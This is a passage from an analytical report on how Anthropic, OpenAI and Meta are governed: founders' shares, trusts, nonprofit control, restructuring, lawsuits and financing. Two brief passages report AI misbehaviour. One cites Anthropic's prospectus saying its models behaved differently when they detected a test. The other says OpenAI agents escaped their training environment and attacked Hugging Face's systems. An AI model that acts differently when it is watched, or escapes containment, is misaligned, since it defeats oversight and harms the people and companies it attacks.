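The "general vote" covers whatever the company puts to shareholders as a whole, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. The 50.1% and the trust's four seats are therefore different kinds of power and can't meaningfully be added together.

Class N keeps Anthropic's biggest business partners from also becoming its most powerful voters. Zinner reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering and Google 13.4%. At a company with one vote per share, they would together have 28% of the votes, close to the 30% that Bebchuk considers enough for control in practice. As part of the listing, seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of Class N stock. Several of them also have supply contracts that give them influence apart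 from voting.

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its whole stake on the market, the buyers would get votes, but they would share the same 49.9% with everyone else. Neither that sale nor issuing more stock would reduce the founders' 50.1%.

Anthropic also gave 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund can donate to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. The fund's shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price.

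Like the Carlsberg Foundation, the fund has more to give when its company does well. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, the fund would have about $7 billion less to give away. Directors who wanted to release the model could cite that figure to argue that the delay hurts the public as well as investors, while the harm that the delay might prevent would be much harder to quantify.

### How a board election works

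Suppose an activist fund buys Anthropic stock and nominates three directors who promise to cut research that doesn't bring in revenue. It can compete only for the three seats in the general vote. Even if every Class A stockholder supports its candidates, they get 49.9% of the votes and the founders' candidates get 50.1%. The founders hold 50.1% of all possible votes, so lower turnout among Class A stockholders increases the founders' percentage of the votes cast. If only 80% of Class A shares vote, the founders' single share accounts for about 56%.

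The founders also each own about 240 million Class A shares. Together, those shares are roughly 10% of the company and, since at least a third of the stock has no vote, around 15% of Class A. If the founders vote them the same way, they have about 57% of the general vote.

The trust fills the other four seats without a general vote, but according to Zinner, one of the four needs an additional approval. If that approval must come from the founders or the rest of the board, the trustees can fill only three of the seven seats by themselves.

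Before the listing, holders of preferred stock elected one director, and this was the only board seat that outside investors controlled. The listing moved that seat to the general vote, which in effect gave it to the founders.

The founders hold their special share through a limited liability company, the Founder LLC. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Anthropic's description of them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They decide by majority how to vote the share, so no founder has control alone, unlike Zuckerberg at Meta or Musk at SpaceX.

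If a majority of the founders can't agree, their share generally follows the public vote. Say three founders want one candidate, three want another, and the seventh abstains. If Class A holders favour the first candidate by 60% to 40%, the founders' share splits in the same proportion and the first candidate wins. While the founders' share exists, public shareholders can decide an election only when the founders are deadlocked in this way. At Palantir, a deadlock counts as a vote against most proposals.

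If one of the seven founders leaves, a deadlock becomes more likely, because six people can split evenly without anyone abstaining. Departures also reduce the number of founders needed for control. If only three remained, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes.

The founders' share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Class A holders then elect the three general directors themselves. This could be decades away, and it may not happen while the company resembles what it is today. Mowshowitz expects the founders to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely", and the trust to run it once enough of them have gone. The fading premium at dual-class companies is a reason to worry about a share with no fixed end date.

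The board will become harder for a hostile investor to take over when the founders' share lapses. Reuters reports that it will then become a staggered board, with directors serving three-year terms. Its seven members would be split into groups of two, two and three, with one group elected each year. If the trust had also lost its power by then, a hostile investor would need to win at least two annual elections to get four seats. Most large US companies have dropped staggered boards this century and now elect every director each year.

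### Who can overrule the trust now?

The general vote does not elect or remove the trust's directors, so neither public shareholders, who hold less than half of that vote, nor the founders can use it to replace them. If all four trust seats are full, the trust's directors could vote four to three to delay a model or dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. At SpaceX, by contrast, only holders of Musk's own class of stock can remove him.

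Changing the charter would also be difficult. Only the board can propose an amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on an amendment that would take away the class's special rights. The same obstacles protect Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, and the founders can vote down any proposal to end that status.

If the supermajority rule behind the kill switch survived the listing and counts votes in the usual way, outside investors can no longer use it alone, because they cannot hold more than 49.9% of the votes. The 2024 critics feared that large investors could dissolve the trust. The founders' share makes this less likely, because anyone who wants to try would need the founders' support.

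Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can even overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees join them. This fits other reports about Class E, the employees' stock. Business Standard described it in September as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues, and Popular AI says its holders vote on specified protections. Most likely, certain changes to the trust need approval from both the founders' share and the employees.

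The details are uncertain. Mowshowitz lists the power among his main conclusions but doesn't give the size of the vote, and it is unclear whether "overrule" means reversing one decision, replacing the trustees or abolishing the trust. It is also unclear whether the old supermajority rule still exists alongside the new arrangement. In its final amendment, Anthropic says only that the trust "generally" has authority over its directors, which implies exceptions, and that Class E votes on "certain limited matters".

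If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain the founders only when much of the staff supports it or stays neutral. Employees are an odd group to settle such a dispute. Many joined because of the mission and know more about the models than any trustee, but they also own stock and work for the people whose dispute they would be settling. In a disagreement over whether to hold back a very profitable model, what they know about it might give them reason to hold it back, while their stock gives them reason to release it.

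KSL quotes Anthropic as saying it leaves such routes open to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The company also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't share its mission might acquire the Class T stock. In that case, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit. But the balancing duty is so loose that this would only weakly restrain a new holder who controlled the board.

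### Founders with 10% of the stock, or 2%

The founders' stake is already small for the power they hold, and each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. Together they would then own about 2% of the company, and the gap between their share of the general vote and their share of the company's value would grow from 40 percentage points to 48.

Bebchuk and colleagues' multiplier shows how much this would change the founders' incentives.

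| Founders' combined stake | Value they would give up per $1 of private benefit |
|---|---|
| 10%, roughly the stake at listing | $9 |
| 2%, after giving away 80% | $49 |
| 0.2%, after giving away 98% | $499 |

The last row is included because Lichtenberg reports that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the controlling vote. For comparison, the figure was $6.70 for Zuckerberg and about $1.40 for Musk.

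Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, which is little compared with his stock, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. Larger, vaguer private benefits could matter more than ordinary perks. These include the satisfaction of reducing a danger to humanity and the glory of building the most powerful AI in the world. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve itself. Founders could be attached to that project for either reason or both.

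If holding back a model reduced the company's value by $100 billion, or about 7%, founders with 10% of the stock would lose $10 billion between them. With 2%, they would lose $2 billion and other shareholders would lose $98 billion. If the model is dangerous, it is good that the founders have so little reason to protect the share price. People who want AI companies to put safety first might see the pledge as one of the best features of the arrangement.

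The founders would lose the same $2 billion if they were wrong. They might overestimate the danger, hold the model back for a year, and lose customers to a less careful rival. Or they might spend $100 billion on a reckless project that excited them. A small stake means they lose less money by following their own judgement, but it doesn't improve that judgement.

Two features of Anthropic make the model's figures less alarming. First, four founders normally have to agree, so a benefit to only one of them isn't enough to win a vote. This doesn't protect against benefits they all share, and seven people who founded a company together probably share many beliefs about it. Second, the founders' votes don't elect most of the board, so the trust's directors can stop a wasteful project unless someone overrules them.

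The pledge may also change the founders' incentives less than the arithmetic suggests, because founders who care about the causes they support may well go on caring about the share price after they give their stock away. At the listing price, 80% of their stock is worth about $110 billion, so a 10% fall in the price would cost those causes about $11 billion.

### What Anthropic told its investors

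Anthropic warned in its prospectus that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes or board elections. The trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so its nominating committee does not have to be fully independent. Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, which receives notice of new trustees.

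Buyers paid more than the top of the expected price range after reading this. Their demand shows that a company whose stock is wanted enough can offer the public almost no influence and still raise a record sum. Anthropic didn't need to make concessions, and few future founders in the same position will need to. The price doesn't show that buyers approved of the arrangement, since they might have paid even more for shares with real votes.

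Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. If he is right, it softened its message for investors who had no power to make it do so. Control of the votes does not stop a company that is selling $93.5 billion of stock from caring what buyers think.

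Popular AI objects that the arrangement concentrates decisions about safety and acceptable uses of AI in a small group. Customers and shareholders can do little about those decisions. Legal scholars are treating the arrangement as a test of what corporate governance can do. In *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) discussed the prospectus with the law professor Roberto Tallarita as an experiment in corporate governance. No earlier company of this size has combined a public purpose, a trust and a founders' share.

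Gadinis accepts that trust-elected directors could withstand a fall in the share price, but he doubts that this is enough. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and he thinks people who buy its shares are betting that it will stay trustworthy. Governance can protect the company's promise to stay trustworthy from investor pressure, but someone still has to check whether the company is keeping it.

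Anthropic's own warnings suggest that this will be hard. Gadinis notes that, according to the prospectus, Anthropic's models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and the company may lose visibility into its own processes as its AI model Claude writes most of its code. The trustees rely on directors, who rely on executives, who may not know what a model is doing. The trust can't replace directors over a problem that nobody has reported to it.

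## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days it had agreed to take him back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving. Anthropic's trust has never been in a public dispute like this. OpenAI has since restructured, but a nonprofit still appoints the board of the company that makes ChatGPT.

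### The capped-profit company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) therefore announced a "capped-profit" subsidiary, a for-profit company that could take investors' money but would limit their returns.

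Each investor agreed to a cap in advance, and any profit above it would go to the nonprofit. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment. As TechCrunch pointed out at the time, someone who invested $10 million would not reach the cap until the stake had returned $1 billion, so some people doubted that the cap would ever matter.

The cap could have mattered quite soon. If OpenAI was worth $2 billion (an invented figure) when that investor put in $10 million, the investment bought 0.5% of the company. Ignoring dilution from later share issues, that stake would reach the $1 billion cap once OpenAI was worth $200 billion. At $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's value in October 2025, the stake would be worth $2.5 billion. The investor could keep $1 billion, and the other $1.5 billion would belong to the nonprofit.

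OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors. According to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, OpenAI negotiated the caps with each investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they had fallen to single-digit multiples. But in 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would raise the first-round cap by 20% a year from 2025. If those increases compounded, a cap of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times within ten years.

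The investors had no say over who ran the company. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit owned a small company that managed the for-profit, so the nonprofit's directors controlled both. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter, its statement of principles, came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could own a stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

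Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, so in principle the board could one day deny OpenAI's biggest backer access to its most valuable product.

### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis, lists three co-founders (Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever) and three outsiders (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner). A majority could add or remove directors, so the three outsiders needed one co-founder's vote to act against Altman. Sutskever, the chief scientist, joined them.

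On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, heard the news minutes before the public.

On Saturday, investors including Microsoft and the venture firm Thrive Capital pressed the board to bring Altman back. Thrive had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, and many employees stood to receive large payments from it.

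Altman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as its second interim chief executive in three days. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

By the end of Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Sutskever signed too, and publicly said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

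Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a software executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to keep a seat. Altman did not get his seat back until the following March.

The board kept its legal powers throughout. Altman and Brockman lost their seats on the Friday, leaving four directors, so the three outsiders still had a majority after Sutskever changed sides. Confino (2023) wrote on the Monday that Microsoft could not tell the board what to do, despite having invested billions. Shareholders could not vote the directors out, and a hostile bidder could not buy control.

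The directors gave way because they were about to be in charge of a company with almost no staff. Investors had pressed them all weekend, and the directors had responded by hiring Shear. They agreed to leave only after the employees' letter, so the letter probably swayed them. But investors did much to make the employees' threat to quit believable. Microsoft offered them jobs, had the computers, and already held rights to use OpenAI's technology. Employees also had money at stake in the share sale.

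The directors weakened their position by giving no specific reasons for the dismissal, so staff who might have sympathised had little basis for supporting them. Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information for years, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had dismissed Altman because it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. They had moved quickly, without a full inquiry, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

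If that is right, the events of November 2023 are good evidence about whether directors who answer to no investor can dismiss a chief executive whom the staff want to keep, but they don't show what would happen if a nonprofit board tried to stop a dangerous product. Anthropic's trust-elected directors would face the same difficulty if they tried to dismiss Dario Amodei, whatever the charter says about their majority.

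### Money that depended on a new structure

OpenAI's next two funding rounds came with conditions. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion, and investors could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert its for-profit arm within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank said a planned investment of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

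In December 2024, OpenAI's board was considering a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, as Ghaffary (2024) reported in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*. The nonprofit would survive as a separate charity that owned stock in the company but no longer controlled it. OpenAI's stated reason was that investors putting in large sums wanted ordinary shares.

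Charity law restricted the plan. People who run a charity have to use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state's attorney general can go to court if they don't. OpenAI was a Delaware nonprofit with its headquarters in California, so it had to satisfy the attorneys general of both states. The Markup (2025) reported in January that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had asked how OpenAI intended to move assets out of the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, argued that control of the company was itself an asset the charity held for the public.

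On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision followed talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware Attorney General (2025), also says the new plan followed "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta. In a letter to Bonta's office ten days later, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it had complied with its legal obligations all along.

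The reversal was narrower than it seemed. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) noted that the for-profit would still become a PBC, and Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI would still remove the profit caps. SoftBank's condition concerned the restructuring, and OpenAI could meet it without ending the nonprofit's control. So the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's power to choose the board, and investors got rid of the limit on their profits. Investors had no votes in this decision either, but they had influence because OpenAI needed their money.

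On 28 October 2025, OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, which replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation received 26% of the stock, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, as Fortune (2025) reported.

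### What the nonprofit gave up

Not For Private Gain estimates that before the recapitalisation the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity and the right to all profits above the caps. It exchanged these for the 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion.

To compare the two deals, let X be everything OpenAI ever pays out to its owners, and let C be the most that investors and employees could have received under their caps. Leaving out the 2%, the nonprofit's old claim was worth nothing until X passed C, and X − C after that. Its new claim is worth 0.26 × X, however large or small X is. The two are equal when

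X − C = 0.26 × X, or X = C/0.74, which is about 1.35 × C.

OpenAI has never published C. The table assumes that it was $1 trillion.

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

The new deal is better for the Foundation if OpenAI becomes only a very large company, but much worse if OpenAI makes the enormous profits that AGI might bring, which is the case the caps were designed for. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more stock if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would recover some of the difference.

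The critics think the Foundation received far too little. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that most of OpenAI's future profits belonged to the nonprofit and estimates the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they say that no independent appraiser confirmed the price was fair and that a court could still order OpenAI to hand over more stock.

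OpenAI replies that independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. For comparison, a group led by Elon Musk bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's controlling assets in February 2025, and the board turned it down. Eight months later the nonprofit had stock worth more than that and still had control, although OpenAI's valuation had risen considerably in between. Without knowing C, outsiders can't say which side is right.

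### What the Foundation controls now

The Foundation's Class N stock, which is separate from its 26% stake, gives it the power to appoint every director of OpenAI. As Aguilar and Bracy point out, the Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and keep this power. Anthropic also has a Class N stock, but it carries almost no votes.

OpenAI signed the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the day before it completed the restructuring. According to the memorandum, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or most of its assets, issue more Class N stock, or weaken the rights that come with that stock. It also needs approval to create shares that vote on directors, with some exceptions for Class B stock.

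The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, so it doesn't rule out someone else also being able to remove them. Mondaq's summary of Delaware's conditions describes both powers as exclusive. The difference may not matter much, since the Foundation would choose the replacement either way.

OpenAI's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide a "safety and security" issue, whereas ordinary benefit-corporation law requires them to balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests. A director who voted to release a risky model because the company needed the revenue would break OpenAI's rule.

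The rule depends on what counts as a safety issue, and Aguilar and Bracy say that the company's articles of incorporation don't define the term. Withholding a model that could help someone make a weapon clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether cutting testing time, or moving computers from safety research to a new product, is a safety decision or an ordinary business decision. If it is an ordinary business decision, directors may again weigh stockholders' interests.

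The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model is within the company's own risk limits. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and see its papers. At Anthropic, the trust has to work through the directors it elects, so OpenAI's nonprofit has more direct power over a release.

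OpenAI also accepted these conditions from California:

- a majority of the company's directors must be independent of management;
- within a year, a second Foundation director must serve on the Foundation's board alone;
- the company must report publicly on its mission at least once a year;
- senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter;
- the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors.

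Delaware secured similar commitments, including advance notice of major governance changes and continued access for the Foundation to OpenAI's research and staff.

The notice requirement gives a California attorney general who objects about three weeks to persuade OpenAI or go to court, but no veto. The Foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N stock, so OpenAI's mission lock depends on that board's commitment to it. However, a public official can enforce the lock, whereas only stockholders can sue the directors of an ordinary PBC for neglecting its purpose. Anthropic's trust has no outside supervisor.

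Not For Private Gain compared the safeguards before and after the restructuring. OpenAI kept the requirement for a majority of independent directors and its promise to stop competing and start helping if a safety-conscious rival came close to AGI first. But the nonprofit no longer has a right to govern any AGI that OpenAI develops.

### Nine directors on both boards

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company's board and can replace it at any time. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman and Taylor, also sit on the company's board, so they would be judging their own work.

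OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance the mission and commercial success together. This argument has some merit. In November 2023 the board's outside directors misjudged both the staff and Microsoft, and directors who attend the company's meetings are less likely to make that mistake. On safety issues, the two boards also have the same legal duty, because each may consider only the mission.

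Still, OpenAI's overlap of 82% is far above the level in the Danish evidence, in which companies did best with a small overlap of no more than a quarter. Giving directors the same formal duty also doesn't make them think the same way. A director who spends most meetings on revenue and computing contracts may come to see a delay mainly as a business problem.

The safety committee may have the same weakness. When OpenAI made it independent of management in September 2024, its other members were D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, who all now sit on both boards. If all three are still members, they outnumber the two who serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation's board can also change the committee's powers, though it must notify California before any material change.

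The second Foundation-only director is Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who left Anthropic's trust in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation announced his appointment on 9 September 2026. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and advises the US government's AI standards centre. He joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. In his government job, he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

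OpenAI could have chosen someone less independent than Christiano. When he joined, he warned that AI could soon bring an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level (Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026)). He gives the committee the technical knowledge that Anthropic's current trustees lack, but he has only one vote out of eleven.

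His appointment also reduced the overlap less than the agreement seemed to promise. California's memorandum says that a "current" director will serve only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI said that a second director would "transition" to that role. Both statements suggest that someone would leave the company's board. Instead, OpenAI brought in a new person, and all nine directors kept their seats on both boards.

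### The critics' report card

In autumn 2026, critics of the restructuring published an *OpenAI Report Card* (2026) on its first year. They concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. They noted that the two directors OpenAI added in July, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince, each joined both boards.

The report card also lists deals between OpenAI and companies in which its leaders have a personal stake, many of which came to light in Musk's lawsuit. About two months after signing the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras. Altman has more than $2 billion invested in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion.

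The nonprofit design depends on directors having little to gain from their decisions, so these investments are a problem even without proof that OpenAI overpaid. The 2019 rules dealt only with stakes in OpenAI itself, and a director with no such stake can still profit when OpenAI chooses a supplier the director has invested in. In Bebchuk and colleagues' model, that profit is a private benefit of control.

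According to the report card, OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from the nonprofit's mission during the restructuring and has dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years. It closed the last of these, the Preparedness team, shortly before a serious accident in July 2026. A group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped unnoticed from the closed environment where OpenAI was training them and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California is investigating the accident.

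A committee that can halt a release was of little use here, because the agents escaped during training. It also couldn't act on something OpenAI's staff had not detected. Not For Private Gain asked in November 2025 how much a handful of part-time directors could realistically oversee, and the accident makes that a fair question.

The report card comes from opponents of the deal and gives OpenAI little credit. But the Foundation kept control, the safety committee exists, and Christiano took his seat seven weeks before the deadline. The critics' case is stronger on how OpenAI has used this structure than on whether it broke the agreement.

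### A charity with $167 billion

The Foundation also has a financial reason to want the company to succeed. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and $26.8 billion of rights to more, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It is the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

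OpenAI presents this as an advantage, since the charity grows with the business. But the link also means that caution can cost the charity money, as it can for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund. A 10% fall in OpenAI's stock would cost the Foundation about $14 billion. Under the 2019 design, the nonprofit would have lost little from such a fall while profits stayed below the caps.

For now, the loss would hardly affect the Foundation's work. It gave away about $41 million in 2025, so $14 billion would pay for more than 300 years of grants at that rate. It has promised to spend far more, beginning with a $25 billion commitment described in Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. But at present its directors can't plausibly say they need a higher share price to do their charitable work.

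### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it, asked a court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs. He accused the two men of turning a charity into a business for their own gain, and Microsoft of helping them. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

Musk lost the case on 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the time limit barred both of his main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the jury never reached the claim against Microsoft. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury's role was advisory, but Judge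 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day.

Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued is a question of fact. Fortune (2026) quotes her as finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer.

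He is right that the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. The verdict removed the most immediate threat to the new structure without approving it. The attorneys general are in a different position from Musk. Bonta promised not to object only if OpenAI had given him complete and accurate information, and he reserved all his other rights. His office has told EyesOnOpenAI that it is still investigating the company.

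### A listing that keeps moving

On the day OpenAI completed the recapitalisation, Altman said a stock market listing was "the most likely path", given how much capital the company would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). By July 2026 OpenAI had filed the first paperwork for a listing. In September Altman ruled out listing that year and pointed to the risks of AI (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). He told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

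Money may have had as much to do with the timing. In September OpenAI was trying to raise $30 billion privately at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors were less interested than it had hoped, and it cut the target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). By early November it had reportedly raised $11 billion at that valuation (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026). It now expects to list in the first half of 2027.

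People who buy the stock will not be able to choose the board while the Foundation holds the Class N shares. Aguilar and Bracy want the Securities and Exchange Commission to pause the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses what this arrangement could cost investors. They warn that the Foundation has a legal duty to put its mission ahead of the share price and could act on that duty at any time.

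This is hard to reconcile with the report card's complaint that the Foundation's directors are too close to the company to put the mission first. If the complaint is right, investors have little to fear from the Foundation itself, and would have more to fear from an attorney general or a court that made it act like a charity.

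## Pressure that does not depend on shareholder votes

Investors without votes can still pressure a company that needs their money, as they did at OpenAI. This works whether founders, a trust or a nonprofit controls the board.

### Selling instead of voting

In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can stay and try to change it, which he called "voice", or leave, which he called "exit". Shareholders use voice when they vote for new directors and exit when they sell their shares. Super-voting shares and mission locks weaken shareholders' voice, but shareholders can still sell.

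A single sale does not directly harm the company, because another investor buys the shares and the company keeps the money it raised by issuing them. But if many shareholders want to sell, the share price falls. Stock then becomes a less attractive way to pay staff, and the company has to issue more of it to raise the same amount. Investors can also refuse to buy the next time the company needs money, or set conditions for buying.

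Suppliers, employees and customers can leave too. Their power comes from what the company needs from them, so voting rules do little to reduce it.

### New money for Meta

Zuckerberg's 61% of the votes lets him decide what Meta builds, but the company has turned to investors to help pay for it. Almazora (2026) reports in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow* that in October 2026 Meta planned to sell up to $95 billion of stock, its largest stock sale ever, as AI spending drained its cash flow. Zinner (2026) estimates in *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* that capital spending took only about three-fifths of Meta's operating cash flow in 2025, so the nearly $30 billion it borrowed that year was optional.

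Meta launched about $35 billion of its $95 billion stock sale immediately, partly as preferred stock that must later convert into ordinary shares. It priced 40 million Class A shares at $625 each, for a total of $25 billion (EconoTimes, *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share*, 2026). The other $60 billion or so would come from non-voting shares like those Facebook gave up on in 2017. Meta had created the new class only the week before (Hoffman, *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*, 2026). The sale of these shares has no agreed terms and will not start before 2027 (EconoTimes, *Meta Launches $35 Billion Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More*, 2026).

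The sale hardly affects Zuckerberg's control, because the 40 million shares are less than 2% of Meta's stock and the non-voting shares would not dilute his votes. Buyers still influence the price, but a lower price would not dilute existing shareholders much more. To raise $60 billion, Meta would have to issue 96 million shares at $625 or 120 million at $500, and the extra 24 million are only about 1% of the company. Investors would have far more power if they refused to buy, because Meta would then have to borrow more or cut its AI spending.

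Meta also reduced the risk that investors would change their minds about the $25 billion. It used forward sales, in which banks supply shares to buyers now and the company delivers new shares to the banks later, at a price set largely in advance. Meta expects to collect about $24.9 billion by November 2027. It said the money from the preferred stock would go to "general corporate purposes", which leaves Zuckerberg free to decide how to spend it. The sale shows that Meta wants outside money, but it doesn't show that investors used its desire for money to change its plans.

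### Suppliers that finance Anthropic

Anthropic relies more heavily on other companies because it rents most of its computing power. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft require minimum payments "regardless of actual usage". The table shows its largest disclosed contracts, with the Google figure updated from the company's November filing.

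| Supplier | Commitment | If Anthropic wants to leave or can't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Can leave only if Google seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Same as Google |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion by May 2033 | Same as Google, but can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| Broadcom | $125.2 billion over five years | Certain defaults can make much of it due at once |
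| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, starting in early 2027 |

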